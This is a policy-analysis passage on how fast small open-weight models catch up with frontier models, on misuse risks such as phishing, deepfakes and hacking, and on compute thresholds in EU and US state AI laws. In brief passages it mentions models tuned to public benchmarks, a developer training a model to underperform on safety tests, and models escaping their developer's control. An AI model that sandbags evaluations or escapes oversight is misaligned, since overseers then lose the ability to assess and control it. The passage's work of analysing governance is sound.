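| Test | Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion) | Gemma 4 E4B (8 billion) | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail agent test | 29.4% | 57.5% | 85.5% | 86.4% | 6.6% |
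| Competition mathematics | 37.5% | 42.5% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| Competitive programming | 44.0% | 52.0% | 77.1% | 80.0% | 29.1% |
| Hard science questions | 43.4% | 58.6% | 82.3% | 84.3% | 42.4% |
| Multilingual knowledge | 60.0% | 69.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 67.6% |

In the retail test, a model acts as a shop's customer service agent and uses the shop's software to handle requests. E4B scored 57.5%, almost nine times the score of the older Gemma 3 27B, which has more than three times as many parameters. But E4B scored about 29 percentage points lower than the 31-billion-parameter model of its own generation.

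E4B beat Gemma 3 by less than two points on multilingual knowledge, and the smaller E2B scored below Gemma 3. Part of the improvement on the other tests comes from reasoning, because all four Gemma 4 models worked through the problems before answering and Gemma 3 did not. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of better training from the effect of this extra reasoning.

### Three different lags

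Another way to measure the speed is to count the months a weaker class of models takes to reach the level of the best ones. This lag depends heavily on the class, and reports about "open models" usually concern models far too large to run on a laptop.

Leading open models are a few months behind leading closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on hacking. The strongest open model it covers is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025.

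The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability averaged four months in early 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed in hacking and widened slightly overall, but both changes are too small to be sure of.

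A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a combined index of tests, had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so few people can run it at home. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one top-of-the-range gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. Such a card can hold a compressed model of up to roughly 30 billion parameters.

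That lag may since have shortened. In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this 27-billion-parameter model was only one point behind GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, released in early March, the 27-billion-parameter model was a little over five months behind the closed frontier. This figure is rough because the index changes from time to time. Ahmad Osman predicted in a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on a 32 GB gaming card by late 2027. That forecast looks cautious, because on this one index it had nearly come true by August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2's release.

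Nobody seems to have published a regular estimate for models under 10 billion parameters, but Epoch AI's data allow one comparison. In May 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 8.2 billion parameters that scored 42 on an earlier version of the same index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight and a half months earlier in September 2024, had scored 43. The first model in the data that fitted on a gaming card and scored at least 42 was QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, almost three months before DeepSeek's small model.

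| Models | Compared with | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open models | Best closed models, general ability | Early 2026 | About 4 months (Epoch AI) |
| Best open models | Best closed models, short hacking tasks | June 2026 | 4 months (AISI) |
| Best open models | Best closed models, long simulated attacks | June 2026 | Almost 7 months (AISI) |
| Best open models | Best closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI) |
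| Models for one gaming card | Best models of any kind | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months (Epoch AI) |
| Models for one gaming card | Best closed models | August 2026 | Roughly 5 months |
| Models under 10 billion parameters | Best closed models | May 2025 | About 8.5 months |
| Models under 10 billion parameters | Models for one gaming card | May 2025 | Almost 3 months |

The figures for small models are based on one model and one index, and measure general ability. No comparable estimate exists for hacking, chemistry or fraud.

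### Why small models improve

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Llama 3 8B had almost 1,900 tokens of training text per parameter. Epoch AI found that recent open models had about 20 times as much text per parameter as influential 2022 research recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute. This costs the developer more but saves memory for everyone who later runs the model. Developers have also become better at selecting training text.

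Distillation helps too, although the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek trained an 8.2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning written by its much larger R1, and the resulting model matched o1-mini. Yet Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and trimmed models usually had a lower density (capability per parameter) than the models they came from. Their study appeared just before DeepSeek showed how well small models could learn from worked reasoning, so its findings may have little bearing on that method, which now matters most.

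A small model can make up for some of its weakness by doing extra reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) ranks Qwen3.5 9B as the most capable model under 10 billion parameters in March 2026, but the model generated more than 200 million tokens to complete the index. A laptop that produces 20 tokens per second would need almost four months to generate that many. Someone misusing a model would need it to solve fewer problems than the index contains, but may still wait a long time for each answer.

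Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why the leading developers can stay ahead even as abilities move into cheaper models. They describe two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is a fall in the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for instance, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can build a better model. The companies that spend the most will therefore usually be the first to reach a new ability, dangerous or not, and will already have better models by the time others reach it.

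The lead stops mattering when better performance no longer helps with a task. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Writing generic phishing emails is probably an example. Models already write them about as well as people do, so a fraudster gains little from using the newest model. A complicated attack on a well-defended network is probably still far from its ceiling.

This account assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, but open weights let them use models that others have trained. Access to small models therefore spreads in jumps, when a few companies choose to release them, and may spread much sooner than training costs alone would suggest.

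### What the trends leave out

Suppose a closed model gains some dangerous ability in January 2027. If small models catch up as quickly as they did on general tests in 2025, a model under 10 billion parameters would have the ability eight or nine months later, around October 2027. It could happen much sooner or much later, depending on what the ability requires.

Test scores can exaggerate what a model can do, because developers tune models to well-known tests. When CAISI ran a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a software test that CAISI had never published, they scored 42% and 61%. Z.ai had ranked its model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test. The unpublished test may also be harder in ways that suit the closed models, so tuning might not explain the whole difference.

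Epoch AI thinks small open models are especially likely to have such tuning, and warns that their real lag behind closed models may be longer. If the 8.2-billion-parameter model actually matched only closed models from six months before o1-mini, the forecast would move from October 2027 to about April 2028.

But an offender can also train a small model for a single task, like the 4-billion-parameter one that learned to take control of Linux computers. Such a model might be ready well before October 2027, and perhaps before any general-purpose model of its size.

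Factual knowledge follows a different pattern, because a small model has room for only a limited number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on more than 1,300 facts that they could not work out from other knowledge. These ranged from well-known facts to very obscure ones, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. However good the training, a model can store only about 2 to 4 bits of such information per parameter.

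Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models were barely more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The densing law would have predicted a rise of 1.29 points a month. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token.

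Models that score well overall can have the same weakness. In April, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis's general index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But on a factual test that penalises wrong answers, they scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10.

If a dangerous ability depends on remembering a wide range of obscure facts, the October 2027 forecast has no basis, and the ability may never fit in a model of 8 billion parameters. This limit offers limited protection, because an offender rarely needs obscure facts about every subject. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits, and a million facts at 100 bits each would take up less than 1% of that. A developer could fit a great deal about one subject into a small model by training it on the right text. O'Brien and colleagues did the reverse, removing one subject by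 filtering the training text. A search tool could fill some of the remaining gaps.

Small models would probably also take longer to match large ones on long tasks. Two models that succeed at 98% and 95% of steps would look almost equal on a test of single steps. But in a 32-step attack in which every step must work the first time, the first would finish about 52% of the time and the second only about 19%.

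AISI's comparison also found a longer lag on long tasks, with nearly seven months on long attacks and four on short tasks. If small models fall behind on long tasks in the same proportion, their lag grows from nine months to about 16, and the forecast moves to May 2028. That is a guess based on thin evidence. AISI treats the long attacks as the weaker comparison because it ran fewer of them, and it could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

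Small models seem to fall further behind larger ones as tests become longer and more practical. *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* compares two models released within weeks of each other on a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index, which includes office work, automation and operating a computer by command line. The small model scores 14 points and Claude scores 30, though some of those figures are estimates. The index also tests factual knowledge, so the gap is only partly due to long tasks.

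### Time to prepare

People who worry less about open models reply that the lag gives defenders a warning, because society can prepare after a leading model shows a dangerous ability and before that ability becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". AISI makes a similar point about hacking and calls the gap "preparation time". Anthropic tried to use such a period by limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

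Pilz and colleagues add that defenders can use the leading models themselves. A company with a stronger model might detect attacks by people with weaker ones, or run more copies of it. But they also point out that some technologies still favour the attacker. Even with a very capable protein model, for example, defenders might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

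Defenders would be unwise to rely on the longer lag for small models, because an attacker who can rent computers can run a large model instead of waiting for one that fits on a laptop. AISI estimates that one run of its long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both large open models. The extra lag helps only against people who cannot use rented computers or who avoid them for fear of leaving a trace.

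Defenders can also have much less time to prepare than the full lag. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer may not discover everything its model can do until many people are using it, and defenders get no warning of an ability until it is discovered. A head start of several months also does not help users who have not yet received a fix that attackers can already read. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

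Past lags may not predict the next one. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and it does not assume that open models will match them after the usual lag. On CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws, the open model GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57%. Defenders might therefore have longer than usual to prepare, though Epoch AI's October estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months gives little sign of this.

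## Compute thresholds in law and the small models below them

The EU and three American states try to get early notice of dangerous AI abilities by placing duties on developers who use large amounts of training compute. Small models fall far below the higher thresholds, so their developers have few or no duties under these laws. How much this matters depends on whether small models can cause the kind of harm lawmakers had in mind, and whether a lower threshold would prevent any of it.

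### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on developers of "general-purpose" models and further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says this amount of compute is typically used to train a model with 1 billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold comes from non-binding guidelines, under which a model above it may not count as general-purpose and one below it still may.

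Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above the threshold is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A small model that is good at one harmful task would probably not qualify.

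Open models are exempt from the documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and share them without payment and the developer publishes the weights and design. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption. Developers of most small open models therefore only need a copyright policy and a summary of training content, neither of which has much to do with misuse.

### California, New York and Illinois

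California's law SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Developers of these models must publish a report on each one at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

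New York's RAISE Act originally went further. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, amendments signed in March 2026 replaced most of its definitions with California's, including the compute threshold and the revenue test. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois also set its threshold at 10^26 operations and is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports the same $500 million revenue test and a 2028 start for many of the duties.

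### How far below the thresholds small models are

Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. That is 14 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 139 times below the American one. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after

10^25 / (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 208 trillion training tokens,

about 14 times as many as Llama 3 used.

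| Threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Llama 3 8B | Tokens needed by an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 7 times lower | 2.1 trillion |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 14 times higher | 208 trillion |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | 139 times higher | 2,083 trillion |

Qwen3-8B comes closer, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but that is still only about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of training text per parameter has been roughly tripling each year. If that continued, a model of this size could cross the threshold within two years of Qwen3-8B's release, though developers may not find enough good text. The American threshold would still be ten times higher.

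Some large models are also below the thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the open model that more than doubled people's scores in the penetration testing trial, stores over 552 billion parameters but uses at most 16 billion for each token. By the same formula, it would need about 104 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so it may well be below both thresholds. A model can therefore provide substantial uplift with modest training compute but be far too large to run on a laptop.

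### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 8B, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. At that rate, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $240,000. The final training runs that taught a 4-billion-parameter model to take control of Linux computers cost an estimated $121. Anyone who did cross the one-third threshold would only have to document the changes and the new training data.

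The American laws count the compute used for fine-tuning together with the compute used in the original training run. But California's law and the amending bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) both define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it at home with little compute therefore appears to have no duties, however much compute the original developer used.

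Distillation is harder to deal with. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the larger parent model. New York's original law treated models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves. This applied if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendments removed the distillation clause.

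Its removal probably made little difference to small models. At the price per FLOP given by Pistillo and Villalobos, $5 million would buy about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the compute used for Qwen3-8B. A developer could have distilled a model of that size for much less than $5 million, so the original law would not have covered it either.

### Harms that a lower threshold would not cover

Even without the compute threshold, the state laws would not cover most of the recorded harm from small models. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or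 user's control. Thousands of separate phishing emails or fake nudes do not fit that definition.

Both states also exclude risks from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the search baseline, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds does not create a catastrophic risk under these laws. Help that people could already get from other AI models still counts, so the laws avoid the moving baseline that critics of marginal risk object to.

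California's legislators knowingly left smaller models out of SB 53. They wrote in its findings that the state should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. This review is unlikely to bring in small models, because its purpose is to keep the definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier".

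### Ways to gain ability without crossing a threshold

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. According to the summary in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the link between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore improvements people make after training. A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but users can keep finding better ways to prompt it, connect it to tools or let it reason for longer.

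Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds but examine how developers could get around them. Besides fine-tuning, they describe reusing existing models, enlarging a trained model instead of starting again, and spending more compute when the model runs. In one scenario, a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. They propose covering any model derived from one that exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made by reuse.

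The tenfold figure is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos's examples range from a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5, to a model that took 50 times less compute than its parent. Some compare model sizes rather than training compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments were not designed to measure the saving. The lower thresholds would also not cover every small model. In the EU, the reduced threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover a distilled model trained with as much compute as Qwen3-8B, but not one trained with as much as Llama 3 8B. In the US, the equivalent threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover neither.

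### Compute spent when the model runs

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers models that improve mainly by using more compute on each answer. As a rule of thumb, Ord treats a tenfold increase in compute at run time as worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, or roughly a fivefold increase. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 10,000 times as much compute to answer would therefore gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

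By that rule, Llama 3 8B would need about 43 times its normal run-time compute to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and about 1,150 times to perform like one trained with 10^26. If an ordinary answer takes 30 seconds on a laptop, the same answer would take about 21 minutes at the first level and nearly ten hours at the second. Someone might wait that long to solve one hard problem, but would not wait that long for each of thousands of phishing emails.

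This is probably harder than the rule implies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, outside mathematics and programming, the gains level off once extra run-time compute has replaced about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Ord also expects the largest gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check. An attacker can test whether an exploit works and try again, so extra run-time compute should help more with hacking than with a laboratory procedure. Run-time compute also can't supply facts the model never learned. Newer small models already reason at length before they answer, so their published scores include some of these gains.

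But Ord also concludes that open models would spread dangerous abilities less if strong performance comes to depend on expensive computing at run time. People who download the models would have to pay for that computing themselves, which would make the models less useful to everyone, including criminals. The effect would be greatest for people with only a laptop.

Regulators could also count run-time compute, but the amount depends on how each person uses the model. Ord points out that current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and that including run-time compute would require identifying dangerous uses instead. The developer of an open model cannot know in advance how long each user will run it.

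### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri argues that thresholds leave serious gaps because criminals can run harmful campaigns on ordinary computers. The argument rests on simulations of four past or typical campaigns:

- **Disinformation:** 50,000 to 100,000 short posts, about the scale of a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum.
- **Phishing:** 2,500 to 25,000 emails to the staff of one company, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the network equipment maker Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
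- **Voice cloning:** a live telephone call in which one model transcribes the victim's words, another writes a reply and a third speaks it, all within a second or two.
- **Fake nudes:** 75,000 to 150,000 images made over two to three months.

Puri measured how much computing several small open models needed to produce text, speech and images, then ran many simulations that varied message length, model size and other details. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work the simulations left out, such as researching a victim. Large parts of the estimated ranges were still within reach of a single desktop chip, Apple's M2 Ultra.

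These results show that the campaigns are affordable. Whether they would work depends on whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, as Puri assumes, and the evidence for that varies by task.

It is strongest for fake nudes, because people already make them in large numbers with generators far smaller than 30 billion parameters. It is also fairly strong for short political posts, which mainly need to be coherent. But a disinformation campaign also needs thousands of accounts that the platform does not block, which a model does not provide. The number of posts also does not measure how many people changed their minds.

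For phishing, Puri relies on an experiment in which emails written with Claude 3.5 did as well as experts' emails. Puri extends this result to smaller models because open models with up to 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on a public ranking based on users' votes. Those votes rate general chatbot answers, so they are weak evidence about fraud. Czybik and colleagues tested open models more directly and found that the models' personalised emails got fewer than half as many clicks as emails written by people. The simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls employees' email accounts, which may be the hardest part of the fraud.

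The live voice call is the least certain. Puri shows that the computing is fast enough for a live call, but cites no test in which a small model kept a suspicious relative talking and persuaded them to send money. Even where the assumption holds at 30 billion parameters, it may not hold below 10 billion.

### Whether a lower limit on computing would help

Puri concludes that if regulators restricted computing tightly enough to stop such campaigns, they would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work. Puri reports that each of five ordinary workloads needed more computing than any of the campaigns, but the paper's figures don't support that for all five. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Writing 50,000 posts of 50 tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 10^16 operations, and writing 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter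 model takes about 6 × 10^17. The table compares these totals with Puri's estimates for the ordinary workloads.

| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for eight hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
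| Writing the disinformation posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The call centre and the email filter need much less computing power than the disinformation campaign. The broader conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop the protein research and the training of the recommendation system, and could interfere with the automated driving.

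However, the campaigns all involve running models, while the legal thresholds apply to training them. The largest version of the disinformation campaign takes about 17 million times less computing than the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Puri's comparison is therefore a stronger argument against metering computers or restricting chip sales than against training thresholds.

But a training threshold low enough to cover small language models would have a similar problem. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024, compared with about 20 above 10^25. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's eight example models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If everyone who trained such a model had to meet the duties for systemic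 risk, regulators would have to supervise many harmless projects. They would probably still miss the tiny image generators that have done some of the best-documented harm.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that critics such as Hooker misunderstand what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk, and that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous. They recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely. Evaluations of those models should then help determine which precautions the developer has to take.

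Compute suits that purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. It is easy to calculate, and companies that rent out computers could help verify it. Models trained with more compute also cost more, so the duties fall on developers who can afford them. Developers can evade the threshold by using less compute, but this normally makes the model weaker unless they also improve their methods. Heim and Koessler believe that most AI rules should not depend on compute, and that other laws should deal with some of the risks from smaller models.

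This is a good defence of thresholds as a way to spot new abilities. A regulator who learns of a new ability from a leading developer has some time to act before small models catch up. In 2025, they took about eight or nine months to do so on general tests. But the regulator gains only a warning, because neither the EU's threshold nor the American ones would require the developer of the later small model to do anything about the same ability.

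Heim and Koessler also see reasons to move thresholds in either direction. Regulators could lower them because better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Regulators could also raise thresholds if models just above them prove fairly harmless, or if society gets better at coping with misuse. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would move it even further from small models.

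### If leading models stay below 10^26

The filter would be less reliable if some of the most capable models stayed below the threshold. Ord gives OpenAI's deep research as a possible example. It can use a lot of computing power on each answer, so it may outperform a model trained with 10^26 FLOP even if its own training took less.

Such a system would support Hooker's claim that the link between compute and ability is unstable. It would also be a problem for Heim and Koessler, because a filter for the most capable models should catch them. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under California's law, however capable it is. Its developer might still count as a frontier developer because of other models, but the duty to publish a report at release applies only to frontier models.

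It is also uncertain how many models the state laws will cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The numbers could be lower if developers rely more on run-time compute. Outsiders would have trouble checking the numbers because, as Ansari points out, governments in the EU and US have relied on developers' own compute figures.

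Supporters of thresholds can reply that 10^26 is the wrong number. Legislators could lower the American threshold to the EU's 10^25, or add ability tests for models near it.

Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations could bring in more of the leading models, but not Llama 3 8B or Qwen3-8B. A very capable model below 10^26 would not be evidence that small models are dangerous, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations took about 70 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B. Better training methods matter more for small models, because as developers apply them, a fixed compute threshold will exclude increasingly capable small models.

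### Measures before a model is released

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do before its developer publishes it. Testing could identify a dangerous ability in a small model trained with little compute. Puri favours this approach but warns that tests quickly become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. Regulators would also need enough skilled staff to keep improving the tests.

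A test of an open model's published version can also miss what the model could do after cheap fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to address this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by testing a version trained to be as dangerous as possible. Doing the same for every small model and every kind of harm would be expensive, and someone could still train a model for a task that nobody had tested. A more practical law might require such tests only for the most capable small models, defined by test scores instead of compute. General scores alone would not be enough, because *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a narrow focus on advanced abilities can lead people to neglect smaller, specialised tools.

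A test also needs consequences. New York's original law would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that rule and left only a duty to publish information. For an open model, disclosure at release may come too late, since people can download the model the same day.

Filtering the training text could prevent a small model from learning some dangerous facts. The best evidence concerns biology, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. Filtering is much less promising against fraud or harassment, because a model learns to write deceptive or insulting messages from the same ordinary language that makes it useful. Filtering also cannot stop someone from adapting an image generator to depict a neighbour, because the user supplies the photographs.

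Developers can also build in filters for harmful answers or watermarks that identify text, images or speech as AI-generated. Puri notes that a script for a fraudulent phone call may look much like one for ordinary telemarketing, so a filter can't easily separate them. With an open model, the user can usually remove the filter or use software that leaves out the watermark.

### Duties on the sites that host models

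Websites that host models could check uploads, respond to complaints and ban people who repeatedly publish harmful versions. These measures would work particularly well against fake sexual images, since fewer than 3,000 accounts had uploaded all the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues found on one site. Removing a variant would prevent more people from downloading it there and using it to make images of its target.

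A host has much less control over a model once people have copies, as the reposting of GPT-4chan showed. A duty on large hosts could still make harmful models harder to find, especially for beginners, but determined users would move to smaller sites or private groups.

Companies that run models for their customers can watch for misuse and cut off access. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari examines 20 ways to govern models while they run and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Most of these methods depend on a cooperative company between the user and the model. They could have worked against the Russian hackers whose malware relied on Hugging Face's servers, but not against someone who runs a small model on a laptop.

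### Measures that still work after a download

Once someone has a copy of a model, new rules for its developer can't remove the copy or change what it does. Laws against harmful acts still apply to the person using it, and defences can still stop attacks. Neither requires knowing which model the person used or how much compute went into training it.

Fraud and extortion were crimes long before AI, but legislators have had to extend the law on sexual images to cover fakes. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Websites and apps that carry users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies equally to images from a generator with 200 million parameters and images from one with 12 billion. But it does not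 cover someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and shows it to nobody.

Such laws are most likely to deter people the police can find. Many of the offenders in the South Korean and Spanish cases were teenagers who targeted people at their own schools, and investigators could identify them. A fraudster working from another country under a false name has less to fear. Punishment also comes after the harm, which makes it a poor main safeguard against a chemical or biological attack.

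Defences can reduce the harm even when nobody catches the offender. Mail filters and faster software updates work against attackers whether or not they use AI, and a family can agree on a password for calls from a relative in distress asking for money. Puri also suggests tools that detect cloned voices, AI systems that find and repair software flaws, better reporting of incidents, and controls on the materials needed for the most serious attacks. These controls are especially useful against chemical and biological weapons, because a model that can explain a procedure still cannot supply the ingredients.

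Strong defences are expensive, and the people most at risk often can't afford them. Puri cites surveys in which many organisations lacked the money or skilled staff to respond to AI threats. Some attacks would also still be harder to stop than to carry out. For example, producing and distributing a vaccine may take much longer than releasing a pathogen. For that kind of harm, finding a dangerous ability before a small model is released matters much more, because the model would be impossible to recall.
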